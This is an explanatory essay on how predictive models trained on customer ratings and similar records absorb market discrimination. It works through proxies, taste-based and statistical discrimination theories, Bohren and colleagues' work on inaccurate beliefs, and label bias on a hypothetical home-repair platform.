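# Telling learned market discrimination apart from legitimate signal in predictive models

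## How a model comes to depend on race, sex or looks

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past records, that uses known facts about a person or thing to estimate an outcome nobody has yet observed. Firms fit such models to sales, ratings, wages and prices, which partly reflect the prejudices of the people who buy, rate, hire and pay. If shoppers avoid salespeople of one race, those salespeople close fewer sales, and a model fitted to the sales records will predict low sales for the next applicant of that race. This is learned market discrimination, in which predictions change with a trait such as race because people in the market discriminated when the training data were produced. Predictions can also change with race, sex or looks because the trait stands in for information the firm lacks or because it has a real effect on the outcome, and the predictions can be identical in all three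 cases.

### From past records to a cutoff

*Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the standard account of training. The inputs, written X, are what the modeller knows about a case when making the prediction, such as a loan applicant's income and credit history. The outcome, written Y, is what the modeller wants to predict, such as whether the applicant repays. For past cases the modeller has both, and the recorded outcome is called the label. Training means finding a function r that turns inputs into numbers close to the labels. A common method picks the r that minimizes the sum of squared errors, Σ(r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², over the training cases.

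With enough data, the answer to this search is r(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average label among all cases with inputs x. The model then works as a lookup table of averages. Real data never fill the table, since most combinations of inputs appear once or not at all, so the algorithm has to estimate the averages from similar cases. The formula does not include the reason an average is high or low. If raters marked some workers down out of spite, the most accurate prediction of those workers' ratings is still low.

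A lender can turn a prediction into a decision with a cutoff, approving every applicant whose estimated chance of repaying exceeds some number t. The best t is one half if a default costs the lender as much as turning away someone who would have repaid, and higher if a default costs more.

The label is often a stand-in for what the firm cares about. A firm that wants good employees has to pick something it can count. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, points out that performance review scores carry the biases of the managers who wrote the reviews. The number of sales looks more objective, but it depends on how customers respond to different salespeople and on whether the workplace is hostile to some of them.

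*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a workshop of computer scientists, economists and lawyers, traces the prediction of reoffending to the 1920s and automated credit scoring to the middle of the twentieth century. Firms now also use predictive models to screen job applicants, set insurance terms and recommend products, and the property company Zillow uses one to estimate home sale prices. The report lists scale as one of the new features, along with the use of scores in fields they were not designed for and the question of who is accountable for a prediction. Scale matters most here, because an error in a model that reads thousands of CVs affects every applicant of the same kind, whereas one recruiter's odd judgement affects only the few people that recruiter sees.

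Some online labour platforms already enforce cutoffs on customer ratings. Urban Company, an Indian home-services app with more than 52,000 workers, introduced a minimum rating of 4.7 out of 5, according to Privacy International's *Indian gig workers suffer as job requirements tighten*. Workers who fall short must take training, and the company blocks those who then fail to improve. The American cleaning platform Homeaglow asks its cleaners for an average of at least 4.0 stars, according to its *How Do I Keep My Profile In Good Standing?* Both rules apply to ratings that workers have already received, but a predictive model lets a platform apply the same rule to a worker with hardly any ratings.

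### A home-repair platform

Suppose a platform sends plumbers, electricians and handymen to people's homes, and customers rate each job from one to five stars. The platform trains a model on past jobs to predict the star rating from the worker's trade, years of experience, certificates, home address, first name and profile photograph. It shows customers who search the site a list of workers in order of predicted rating, and it stops offering jobs to anyone whose predicted rating falls below 4.5.

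An analyst at the firm then compares two groups of workers, A and B, who differ in race. The average prediction is 4.7 stars for group A and 4.5 for group B.

The cutoff turns a gap of only 0.2 stars into a large difference in how many people lose work. If the predictions in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 stars, half of group B falls below 4.5 and loses its work, compared with about 9% of group A.

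### Why deleting race does not remove it

Race is a protected trait, a characteristic that the law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. In the United States, the main list of protected traits for employment comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and later statutes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that monitors employers under Title VII, reviews the list in its anniversary report (EEOC, 2025): race and colour, national origin, religion, sex, pregnancy, sexual orientation and gender identity, age, disability and genetic information.

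The simplest way for a prediction to depend on a protected trait is for the trait to be an input. If race is an input, for example, the model's prediction changes when the entry for race changes. Many firms therefore delete the race column and assume the problem is solved. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness". Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a university lecture, treats it as a folk theory, because checking the list of inputs is the hardest test to defend, even though it is the easiest to carry out.

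A model can depend on a protected trait that has been left out of its inputs, because other inputs can be proxies, which carry information about the trait without naming it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a first name on a CV as an example of a single input that reveals gender, and a browsing history as an example of a combination of inputs that does.

Suppose the home-repair platform has 1,000 workers, 500 from racial group A and 500 from group B, in a city with a north side and a south side. Four in five A workers live in the north, and four in five B workers live in the south. Ratings depend only on group, so A workers average 4.7 and B workers average 4.5 wherever they live. A model with race as an input predicts those averages. If the side of the city is the only input instead, the model predicts the average rating on each side. That is 4.66 in the north,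 which has 400 A workers and 100 B workers, and 4.54 in the south, where the numbers are reversed.

| Workers | Prediction with race as an input | Prediction with race deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 400 A, north side | 4.70 | 4.66 |
| 100 A, south side | 4.70 | 4.54 |
| 100 B, north side | 4.50 | 4.66 |
| 400 B, south side | 4.50 | 4.54 |

The average prediction is now 4.636 for group A and 4.564 for group B, so the gap has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.072 stars. Every worker on the south side now ranks below every worker on the north side, and 80% of group B lives on the south side. Predictions for the 100 group A workers who live there have dropped too, although nothing about their work or ratings changed.

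Address is a fairly weak clue, and the platform has others. If the remaining inputs together allow a guess at a worker's group that is right with probability p in both groups, the remaining gap is 0.2 × (2p − 1)². With p at 0.8, as above, that gives 0.072. With p at 0.95 it gives 0.162, and at 0.99 it gives 0.192, nearly the full 0.2. Clues that are almost useless individually can together raise p that high. *Classification* notes that in the United States, a visit to the website Pinterest had a small correlation with being female, too small to classify anyone by, but a browsing history contains many such clues. The chapter concludes that when inputs are numerous, a model that used the trait will rely on a substitute once the trait is deleted, and end up as essentially the same function.

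Racial disparities can arise without anyone intending them. *Introduction* recounts a 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery, which found that, in many American cities, a white resident's chance of living in a qualifying neighbourhood was over double a Black resident's. Amazon replied that it had chosen areas for efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. Outsiders do not know whether machine learning was involved, but a model that uses neighbourhood as an input could easily produce the same disparity.

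California's rules on automated hiring tools, which took effect in October 2025, also cover proxies. The California Civil Rights Council announced in *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) that the rules define the term. DCI Consulting (2026) quotes the definition, under which a proxy is a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. According to JD Supra's *California’s Wait Is Nearly Over*, the rules forbid an employer to use an automated system, a test or a proxy that discriminates on a protected basis, but they do not ban proxies as such.

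That restraint is sensible because a proxy can also be real evidence about the outcome. *Introduction* gives the example of the age at which someone began to program, which correlates with gender because of stereotypes about who programs, but also bears on how good a programmer the person is. Years of experience on the home-repair platform may work the same way. If local firms once refused apprenticeships to group B, its members have fewer years in the trade, and less experienced plumbers may well do worse work. Deleting every input that correlates with race would leave the platform with very little to predict from, but keeping them all lets the model use race indirectly. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, concludes that unawareness reduces explicit bias but is generally insufficient on its own. The training algorithm cannot distinguish a stereotype from a useful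 regularity, since both are patterns that lower the error.

### What the 0.2 stars could mean

The analyst has no explanation for the gap. Group B may do worse work on average, perhaps because fewer of its members got proper training. The model may have little information about a new worker and rely on a group average, taken from the ratings of workers who resemble them. Customers may wrongly expect sloppy work from group B and so see it in an ordinary repair. Or raters may dislike group B and give its members fewer stars for that reason. Several of these causes can each account for part of the gap.

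Real platforms have gaps like this. On one freelance marketplace, *Unmasking Hiring Bias* (2025) found women 51.2% more likely than men to receive a rating below five stars, which any of the four explanations could account for. Researchers learned more from data on 100,759 jobs on a home-services platform in the United States and Canada. Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*, an account of work by Sora Jun and colleagues in *Nature*, reports average ratings of 4.79 for white workers and 4.72 for non-white workers, a gap about a third the size of the invented one. But the platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for each dollar white workers earned.

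The platform then replaced the five stars with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without announcing it, and the difference in pay disappeared. This alone does not prove prejudice, since a coarser scale would also hide a small true difference in quality. The team's experiments are stronger evidence, because participants rated identical work by white or non-white workers and the racial gap was larger on the five-star scale. The researchers studied only men, according to their summary, *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*.

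Whether a worker can raise a low prediction depends on its cause. A plumber whose joints leak can take a course to improve, but a plumber whom customers mark down for being Black may take the same course and get the same ratings as before. If the prediction is low only because it reflects a group average, a dozen well-rated jobs would correct it, but a worker below the cutoff gets no jobs.

The firm needs to know the cause because each one calls for a different repair. Poor work calls for training, a model's reliance on group averages calls for more evidence about individuals, and customer bias calls for a new rating scale or a new label. The firm's usual test, which compares predictions with ratings held back from training, won't identify the cause. If customers are prejudiced, the held-back ratings contain the same prejudice, so the model passes and the firm keeps turning away good plumbers.

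*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) uses a hiring example to explain the two main discrimination claims in American employment law. An employer that bases decisions on gender commits disparate treatment, which is illegal. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 10% of female applicants produces a disparate impact, whatever its method, and this is lawful only if the factor behind the difference is closely enough related to job performance. The home-repair platform keeps about 91% of group A workers and 50% of group B workers. If these workers count as employees, the platform's defence depends on whether predicted star ratings reflect the quality of repairs or customers' feelings.

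### Looks

A person's appearance is not a protected trait in most of the United States. No federal law expressly forbids appearance discrimination, according to Dechert's *'You Look Mahvelous!' Avoiding Appearance-Based Discrimination at Work*, though the District of Columbia and Madison, Wisconsin, forbid it. The District's Human Rights Act has 21 protected traits, and *Natural Hair Discrimination is Illegal in the District*, from the D.C. Attorney General's office, lists personal appearance among them. The only aspects of appearance Michigan protects are height and weight, according to JD Supra's *Pretty-Privilege*, while Santa Cruz, California, protects physical characteristics beyond a person's control, which excludes clothes and tattoos. New York City banned height and weight discrimination in employment from November 2023 (Gefen, 2023). People seldom use these laws. An older Press Herald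 article reported zero to nine complaints a year in each city and county that then had one.

Elsewhere, a worker who loses a job over their looks needs another legal ground for a claim. The Florida Bar's *The Beauty and the Beast in the Workplace* describes the usual approach, which is to tie the unprotected feature to race, sex, national origin, religion or disability. The clothing chain Abercrombie & Fitch, which wanted sales staff with a "classic American" look, settled a race discrimination case brought by minority applicants. Age discrimination law can cover looks tied to age, and disability law can in some cases cover weight.

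A model that takes photographs as input mixes these traits in the same way. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes a 2017 dataset built to audit the freelance sites TaskRabbit and Fiverr, for which researchers paid people online to judge each worker's race and gender from the profile picture. The information those people found in the pictures is also available to a model. *Introduction* reports that programs trained on human judgements of beauty to rank faces by attractiveness favoured lighter skin. So finding that the home-repair platform's model favours good-looking workers would not rule out that it depends on race.

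## Prejudice, accurate inference and mistaken belief

An employer who treats two equally promising applicants differently because of their race may dislike one group, may be relying on a correct group average because better information is lacking, or may be relying on an incorrect average. Economists described discrimination based on dislike in the 1950s and discrimination based on correct averages in the 1970s, but most paid little attention to discrimination based on incorrect averages until recently.

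### Taste

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) measures prejudice by what the prejudiced person will pay to indulge it. Suppose firms can hire workers from group A at $20 an hour and equally good workers from group B at $18. An employer whose distaste, which Becker writes as d, is $3 acts as if the B worker cost $21 and hires the A worker. An employer whose d is only $1 counts the B worker at $19 and hires the B worker. *Discrimination* (Williams, 2015), a set of lecture notes, gives the general rule that a firm hires from group B only if the difference in wages is at least d. This is taste-based discrimination, and the employer with the $3 distaste pays $2 an hour more than necessary for the same work.

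The Open University's *Becker's 'employer taste' model* points out that the theory does not explain where the taste comes from. The theory also does not settle which tastes are objectionable. In a passage Williams quotes, Becker remarked that people do not usually speak of prejudice when a man would rather look at a Hollywood actress than at some other woman, but they do when he would rather live next to white people than Black people.

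Competition should reduce the effect of employers' prejudice on wages. Rivals who hire B workers at $18 have lower costs, so they expand, and as they hire more B workers they bid up the B wage. Once unprejudiced firms can employ every B worker, the wage gap closes. Macmillan's textbook chapter *How Bad Is Labor Market Discrimination, or Can Lakisha Catch a Break?* illustrates this with baseball. The Brooklyn Dodgers hired Jackie Robinson in 1947. The first teams to hire Black players gained an advantage, and the others had to follow, even if bigots ran them.

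Wage gaps have lasted much longer than this argument allows. The economist Kenneth Arrow complained that Becker's employer model "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain." Later economists repaired the model by making job search slow and costly. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes one such model from 1995. In it, B workers know that some firms will turn them away, so they accept lower offers, and even unprejudiced firms can pay them less.

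If the distaste belongs to co-workers, A workers act as if their wage were lower by d whenever they work beside B workers. A firm that mixes its teams must pay A workers more to compensate, so even an unprejudiced owner can save money by keeping the groups apart. Competition can then equalize wages while leaving workplaces segregated.

Customers can have the distaste too. Suppose a shop sells lamps for $30, and its customers act as if a lamp cost $5 more when a B salesperson serves them. The shop has to cut the price to $25 or lose the sale, so the B salesperson brings in less money. An unprejudiced owner who pays staff by what they earn for the shop will pay that person less. An owner who ignores the customers' feelings and pays everyone the same will have higher costs than a competitor who pays B staff less. Ulearngo's *Competitive Markets and Discrimination* also notes that unprejudiced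 managers can lose profit by treating people fairly. B workers can avoid some of the damage by finding customers who do not care or jobs out of customers' sight, but market pressure gives the firm no reason to stop paying them less.

### Accurate inference

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, offered a theory of why employers with no distaste for any group might still discriminate. He compared them to a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule not to eat at the hotel. The traveller will sometimes miss a better dinner, but the rule makes sense if the hotel restaurant is probably worse and asking around is too much trouble. An employer who thinks B applicants are less qualified on average, and who cannot easily find out more about each one, will use race in the same way. Phelps credited Arrow with discovering the theory independently in a 1971 memorandum,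 *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*. In a 1973 paper, Arrow added that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, put the theory in the form that economists still use. The employer sees a test score, which is the applicant's true skill plus random error. The best estimate of the skill is

estimate = γ × score + (1 − γ) × group mean

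where γ, the reliability of the score, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. If the test is perfect, γ is 1 and the group mean drops out. If the test is worthless, γ is 0 and every applicant gets the group's average.

Suppose the true mean is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, γ is 0.5, and one applicant from each group scores 70. The estimate is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 65 for the A applicant and 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60 for the B applicant. Any high score is partly luck, and luck probably contributed more to the B applicant's 70 because group B has a lower mean.

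These estimates are right on average. If the employer hired every B applicant who scored 70, their true skill would average 60. But a B applicant whose true skill is 70 will score about 70 and so get an estimate of about 60, 5 points below the estimate for an equally skilled A applicant.

Aigner and Cain denied that this was economic discrimination, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. They argued that paying the two applicants who scored 70 equally would discriminate against group A. Phelps called it discrimination and wrote that it "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical." They disagreed over whether equal pay for equal work applies to group averages or to each person, and the B applicant with a true skill of 70 has good reason to side with Phelps.

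Groups with identical skills can fare differently if the test is less reliable for one of them. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that SAT scores predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white students. Suppose true skill has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, but the test's reliability, γ, is 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B. A score of 70 then gives estimates of 66 and 60 respectively, and a score of 30 gives 34 and 40. These gaps cancel out if the employer hires everyone. If the employer hires only applicants with an estimate above 60, it hires about 13% of group A and 8% of group B, because the less reliable test pulls group B's estimates closer to the mean. The home-repair platform uses a similar cutoff, and its model may well have less information about some groups than others.

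Aigner and Cain doubted that statistical theories explained much of the discrimination they saw. Black workers earned perhaps 10 to 30% less than white workers with the same years of schooling, and Aigner and Cain thought this gap was too large to be explained by employers' caution about uncertain test results. According to Quartz, the economist William Spriggs had a more basic objection. He thought the concept of statistical discrimination showed racism creeping into economic theory, because it treats bigoted beliefs as if they came from observing real differences between groups. An employer can put a false group mean into the formula, and the arithmetic still works.

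### The wrong average

Suppose the employer believes that group B averages 40, when it actually averages 50. The estimate for the B applicant who scored 70 falls to 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55, and the gap between the two applicants grows from 5 points to 10. Accurate inference accounts for 5 of those points and the employer's mistake for the other 5. Discrimination based on mistaken beliefs like this one takes its name from *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2020).

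An employer who knows the true average but dislikes group B would produce the same 10 points. That employer estimates the applicant's skill at 60 and then takes off 5 for the unpleasantness of hiring someone from group B. Mixtures of the two work as well:

| Believed mean of group B | Estimate for a score of 70 | Taken off for dislike | Value the employer acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (true) | 60 | 5 | 55 |
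| 46 | 58 | 3 | 55 |
| 40 | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| 30 | 50 | −5 (a preference for B) | 55 |

These four employers make identical decisions about every applicant, whatever the score, because a wrong mean and a distaste both lower the value an employer places on a B applicant by a fixed amount. A researcher who sends them pairs of identical applications under different names can measure the 10 points but cannot tell how much each cause contributes. *Preference, Prejudice, and Difference* (*Regulation*, 1979) argued that an observer cannot tell from choices alone whether someone is indulging a taste, saving the cost of information or responding to a real difference.

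Data on how people turn out can show that accurate inference does not explain all of a gap, but not whether the rest comes from dislike or mistaken belief. A researcher who learns that the true means are 60 and 50 can calculate that accurate inference explains only 5 of the 10 points. Researchers who use this method, the outcome test, have usually attributed the remainder to prejudice. Bohren and colleagues show that this attribution is valid only if employers' beliefs are accurate. Even a gap of exactly 5 points would not prove that an employer is unbiased, because the employer might exaggerate the difference between the groups and offset that with a preference for group B in this job. The exaggerated belief could then hurt the same worker at promotion time, when the employer no longer feels obliged to help.

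Aigner and Cain considered mistaken beliefs and rejected them as an explanation. Employers who wrongly think group A workers are better will overpay them and lose money to rivals who judge correctly. A prejudiced employer loses money too, but gets some satisfaction from discriminating, so Aigner and Cain found mistaken belief an even less plausible explanation than prejudice. Their argument assumes that employers find out they are wrong. Bohren and colleagues reply that many employers get little or no feedback on their decisions, and an employer who hires hardly anyone from group B has few chances to learn how good its members are.

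Economists mostly sided with Aigner and Cain in practice. Bohren and colleagues reviewed ten leading economics journals from 1990 to 2018 and found 105 papers that tested for discrimination, 102 of which found it. About 62% of the 105 papers discussed whether the source was taste or statistical inference, but only 11 mentioned that the beliefs behind the inference might be wrong, and 7 (6.7%) tested for this. Bohren and colleagues think mistaken belief is a reasonable alternative explanation for the results of nearly all the others.

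### An experiment with known answers

Bohren and colleagues built an experimental labour market in which they knew how productive each worker was. They recruited 589 people online in the United States and India to answer 50 multiple-choice maths questions, and then 577 others to act as employers. Each employer saw 20 profiles listing a worker's age, gender and country along with trivia such as a favourite colour, and named the highest wage they would pay each worker. An employer who hired a worker earned one cent for every question that worker had answered correctly, so an offer in cents can be compared directly with a score. The employers also guessed the average score of each group.

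| Comparison | Gap in wage offers (cents) | True gap in scores | Gap employers believed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian minus American workers | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| Workers up to 33 minus older workers | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 |

Employers offered Indian workers more than Americans, although the Americans had done slightly better. The employers thought the Indian workers had scored 2.72 points higher, which is more than enough to account for the difference in offers. An outcome test would nevertheless classify the employers as prejudiced against Americans.

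Men's scores were 3.32 points higher than women's, but their offers were only 1.05 cents higher, so an outcome test would find prejudice against men. The difference between these two gaps is 2.27. However, employers had underestimated the gap in scores, and using the gap they believed existed reduces the difference to 0.84. Bohren and colleagues hesitate to call even that prejudice, because some employers may have felt that similar offers were fairer.

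The researchers then told the employers the true averages and showed them ten more profiles. The premium for Indian workers halved, from 2.14 to 1.07 cents. The penalty for women rose by 0.64 cents, because the true averages were less favorable to women than the employers had believed. That increase is borderline significant in the simplest comparison, but larger and clearer when each employer's offers are compared with their own earlier ones. Correcting a false belief makes decisions more accurate, but it can either narrow or widen a gap.

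The experiment shows that an outcome test can misclassify mistaken beliefs as prejudice. It can't establish how common mistaken beliefs are outside the laboratory, because the profiles were plain text and the employers knew that researchers were watching, both of which probably reduced any dislike. Some gaps may also mean very little, since employers offered tea drinkers 0.52 cents more than coffee drinkers, about the same premium they offered younger workers over older ones. The team did not ask for the employers' beliefs again, so it could not confirm that the new information had changed those beliefs.

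### Getting at the source

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they believe, as the experiment did. If the employer with the 10-point gap says that group B averages 40, dislike explains none of the gap, and if the answer is 50, dislike explains 5 points of it. People may lie about their beliefs, or invent one to justify what they have already done. To check for this, Bohren and colleagues paid half of their employers for accurate guesses, and those guesses were nearly the same as the unpaid ones.

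When researchers can't ask decision-makers about their beliefs, they can vary how much evidence the decision-makers see. Suppose an applicant from each group takes the same kind of test several times, and both average 70. With more tests, an employer relies less on the group mean, so a gap that comes from beliefs shrinks towards zero, while a distaste of 5 points stays at 5. After one test, the employer with the false belief and the employer with the distaste both show a gap of 10 points. After four tests, the gap is 4 points for the mistaken employer and 7 for the prejudiced one, and after nine tests it is 2 and 6. The extra evidence has to be of the same kind, because if the researcher adds a school record to a test score, the employer may think that one of them means more for group A and the other for group B, and the calculation no longer holds.

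Supplying correct information can both reveal the source of discrimination and correct the decision, but only if someone has that information. Bohren and colleagues give the example of minority baseball pitchers who expect umpires to be biased against them and pitch differently as a result, which lowers their recorded performance. An official who used those records to correct a manager's beliefs would be presenting the effects of the umpires' prejudice as facts about the pitchers' ability.

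### One bad tenant

Most people would call a landlord prejudiced for refusing every applicant from group B after losing three months' rent on their first B tenant, but under economists' definitions the answer is more complicated.

Suppose the landlord first assumed that 10% of B tenants default, the same rate as other tenants, and held that belief about as firmly as if 2 out of 20 previous B tenants had defaulted. If one more B tenant defaults, the estimate rises to 3 out of 21, or 14%. A landlord who rejects anyone with an estimated risk above 12% will then reject every B applicant, and will never rent to the B tenants whose payments would have brought the estimate back down. Bohren and colleagues define a belief as inaccurate when it differs from the truth, however the person came by it. So if the true rate is 10%, the landlord is engaging in inaccurate statistical discrimination, even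 though the revision was sensible.

A landlord who acts as if half of group B will default has gone far beyond the evidence. It would help to know how the landlord reacted when a tenant from group A defaulted. Someone who blames bad luck for a default in group A and race for one in group B is learning by different rules for different groups, which Bohren and colleagues list among the causes of mistaken belief.

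Suppose the landlord sees reliable records showing that B tenants pay as regularly as everyone else. If the landlord then starts renting to them, the earlier refusal came from a belief. If not, it came from a taste, even if the landlord accepts the figures and dreads going through the experience again, because Becker's theory takes tastes as given. The rejected applicant sees only the refusal, which looks the same whatever the landlord's reason.

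### What the terms mean for a model

A model has no dislikes, and nothing in its arithmetic corresponds to Becker's d unless a person puts it there. Bohren and colleagues define taste as a higher hiring threshold for one group, so a designer who sets the cutoff at 60 for group A and 65 for group B has written taste into the code, where anyone with access can find it. Designers' beliefs also affect models and are harder to spot. A designer convinced that star ratings measure the quality of repairs will choose them as the label and see nothing wrong with the result.

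People who use a model's output bring their own beliefs to it. Suppose a model has already applied the inference formula and gives the two applicants from the earlier example 65 and 60. A recruiter who mistakes these for raw test scores, and who knows the true group means, may apply the formula again. This would give the A applicant 62.5 and the B applicant 55, widening the gap from 5 points to 7.5. Both the model and the recruiter used accurate averages, but the B applicant's estimate was lowered twice because of the same group average.

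Training a model most closely resembles statistical discrimination. When the inputs are a noisy score and a group, the average label that a model learns to predict follows Aigner and Cain's formula, with group means that come from data instead of an employer's opinion. Those means can be out of date or come from the wrong place. If group B averaged 40 in the city where a firm collected its data but averages 50 in the city where it uses the model, the model will make the same 5-point error as the mistaken employer. The firm can detect this error by comparing predictions with results in the new city. It can also find out what the model predicts for each group by changing only the group input and running it again, which is easier than getting a recruiter to say honestly how they judge each group.

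Deleting the race column changes how the inference happens, but an applicant may still get the same low estimate. Rose (2022) distinguishes statistical discrimination based on a person's perceived race from direct use of the features people infer race from. A recruiter who sees a first name may guess the applicant's race and then apply a belief about that race, whereas a model can go from the name to a low prediction without using a racial category.

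The people who produced the labels may also be prejudiced. Suppose that plumbers from group B on the home-repair platform do work as good as anyone else's, but customers rate them 0.2 stars lower because they dislike them. A prediction of 4.5 stars for a B plumber is then an accurate inference about ratings but a mistaken belief about the quality of the plumber's work, and the prejudice behind it comes from customers who don't know about the model.

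## How customers' prejudice gets into the training data

A customer's rating of a plumber depends on how good the repair was. It can also depend on how the customer feels about people of the plumber's race, and on accidents such as a traffic jam that made the plumber late. For a single job,

rating = quality + taste + noise

Quality is the average rating that unprejudiced customers would give the work. Taste is the number of stars that customers add or take off because of who the worker is. If they take 0.2 stars off group B's ratings, the taste term for group B is −0.2. The term covers both hostile customers and those who wrongly expect sloppy work from group B and so see it. Noise is everything else, and it averages out to zero over many jobs.

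A model trained on ratings predicts the average rating of workers with the same inputs, which is their average quality plus customers' average taste towards them. Collecting more ratings averages out the noise but not the taste.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove a general version of this in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. If a label differs from the outcome the modeller cares about only by independent noise, adding inputs does not worsen predictions of that outcome. If the difference is systematic, which they call label bias, adding inputs can improve predictions of the label while worsening predictions of the real outcome.

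Firms sometimes remove an unwanted influence from their ratings. In *Discriminating Tastes* (2016), Rosenblat, Barocas and colleagues studied the ride-hailing company Uber, whose drivers then needed an average of about 4.6 stars to keep working. Drivers complained of low ratings for things they could not control, such as navigation faults and surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high. In some markets Uber told drivers that it would ignore ratings from trips with high surge prices. It could do that because it knew which trips had those prices, but it had no record of which passengers took off a star because of the driver's race. Rosenblat and colleagues point out that researchers outside the company could not check the ratings for bias.

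### Labels, inputs, samples and objectives

Customers' prejudice can enter a model through the label, the inputs, the choice of people in the sample, or the objective the firm sets. Star ratings are the obvious example of a label that contains prejudice, but replacing them does not necessarily solve the problem.

Suppose the home-repair platform predicts repeat faults (the same fault returning within 30 days) instead of ratings, but keeps each worker's past average rating as an input. In group A, workers who average 4.6 stars have repeat faults on 6% of jobs, and workers who average 4.4 have them on 10%. Customers' prejudice lowers group B's ratings by 0.2 stars, so B workers who average 4.4 do work worth 4.6 and have repeat faults on 6% of jobs. If the model has no information about race, and the workers who average 4.4 are split evenly between the groups, it predicts 8% for all of them.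 That is too high for the B workers and too low for the A workers, even though the label is free of prejudice. Adding race as an input would correct the error.

Most customers don't leave ratings, so the average depends on who does. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes 25 restaurants in an American chain, where minority and female servers got lower scores and only 18% of customers answered the survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but a firm that averages the raw scores does not. Suppose 10% of the platform's customers are prejudiced and give a B plumber 3.6 stars for work that everyone else rates at 4.6. If every customer responds, B plumbers average 4.5. If 18% of the fair customers respond and 36% of the prejudiced ones do, B plumbers average 4.42. Ratings can also understate prejudice. Prejudiced customers who refuse to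 book B plumbers never rate them, so their prejudice reduces the number of jobs B plumbers get but not their ratings.

A firm that measures quality perfectly can still choose an objective that depends on customers' prejudice. Suppose the platform ranks workers by expected bookings, and 10 of every 100 customers who view a group A plumber's profile make a booking, compared with 8 of every 100 for an equally good group B plumber. Group B plumbers then appear lower in the list. The model's predictions are accurate, because customers do book these plumbers less often. This is customer discrimination, as in the case of the lamp shop. Rosenblat and colleagues warn that rating systems let companies act on preferences that the law would forbid them to act on directly.

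### Two worlds with the same ratings

Suppose ratings on the platform average 4.6 for group A and 4.4 for group B. The gap could exist because customers rate group B 0.2 stars lower for equally good work, or because customers rate fairly and group B's work is worse.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of group A's work | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Quality of group B's work | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Customers' taste towards group B | −0.2 | 0 |
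| Average rating, group A | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Average rating, group B | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Repeat faults, group A | 6% | 6% |
| Repeat faults, group B | 6% | 10% |

The ratings in the two worlds can match job by job as well as on average. A B plumber in world 1 who deserves 4.7 but gets 4.5 has the same record as a B plumber in world 2 who deserves and gets 4.5. Since the ratings are identical, training produces the same model in both worlds.

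That model can also be perfectly calibrated, meaning that workers predicted to get 4.4 stars go on to average 4.4, and likewise for every other prediction. The model passes this check even in world 1, because the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old ones. Any other test that uses only ratings and inputs will also give the same result in both worlds.

The ratings show only that quality and taste add up to 4.4, so Group B's work might be worth 4.5 with 0.1 docked, or 4.7 with 0.3 docked, among other combinations. Johnson et al. (2016) make a similar argument about fairness in general, that defining it precisely requires data on every relevant variable.

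Repeat faults can separate the worlds because they measure quality without relying on the ratings. The analyst should compare A and B workers who have the same average rating. At 4.4 stars, A workers have repeat faults on 10% of jobs. If B workers at 4.4 also have 10%, a rating means the same thing in both groups, as in world 2. If they have 6%, customers are giving group B the same rating for better work. A rate of 8% would mean that about half of the 0.2-star gap is taste and half is quality. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 6% and 10%, the analyst needs about 700 jobs from each group, which a large platform could collect quickly.

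The outside measure has to be free of the same prejudice. A customer who dislikes group B may report a dripping joint that they would have forgiven from an A plumber, which makes B's work look worse. The customer may also take the next job to another firm without telling the platform, which makes B's work look better. Inspectors who don't know who did the repair would avoid both problems, though they cost money. The analyst also has to compare similar jobs, because B plumbers will have more repeat faults if the dispatcher sends them to older houses. Star ratings also cover things that repeat faults miss, such as whether the plumber arrived on time.

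### What deleting race does in each world

Deleting race leaves much of the gap in place, as it did with the north and south sides of the city. A model that uses only postcode predicts 4.44 stars in postcodes where 80% of the plumbers are from group B and 4.56 where 20% are. This gap of 0.12 is the same in both worlds, but it comes entirely from customers' prejudice in world 1 and is real, if imprecise, evidence of quality in world 2.

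The platform could delete the postcode too, but removing proxies one at a time can increase the disparity. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) gives a simulated example in which deleting one of two proxies raised the measured disparity from 14.0% to 24.8%. The outcome depended on the combination of the two inputs, which together carried information about the group.

Deleting race can still improve predictions of quality. Suppose an A plumber and a B plumber in world 1 each average 4.4 stars after a few jobs, and the reliability of that average is 0.5. Aigner and Cain's formula predicts a future rating of 0.5 × 4.4 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 4.5 for the A plumber and 4.4 for the B plumber. But the B plumber earned those 4.4 stars despite the dock, so the best estimate of the B plumber's quality is 4.6, compared with 4.5 for the A plumber. Using race moves the prediction in the wrong direction, so the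 platform would judge quality better without it.

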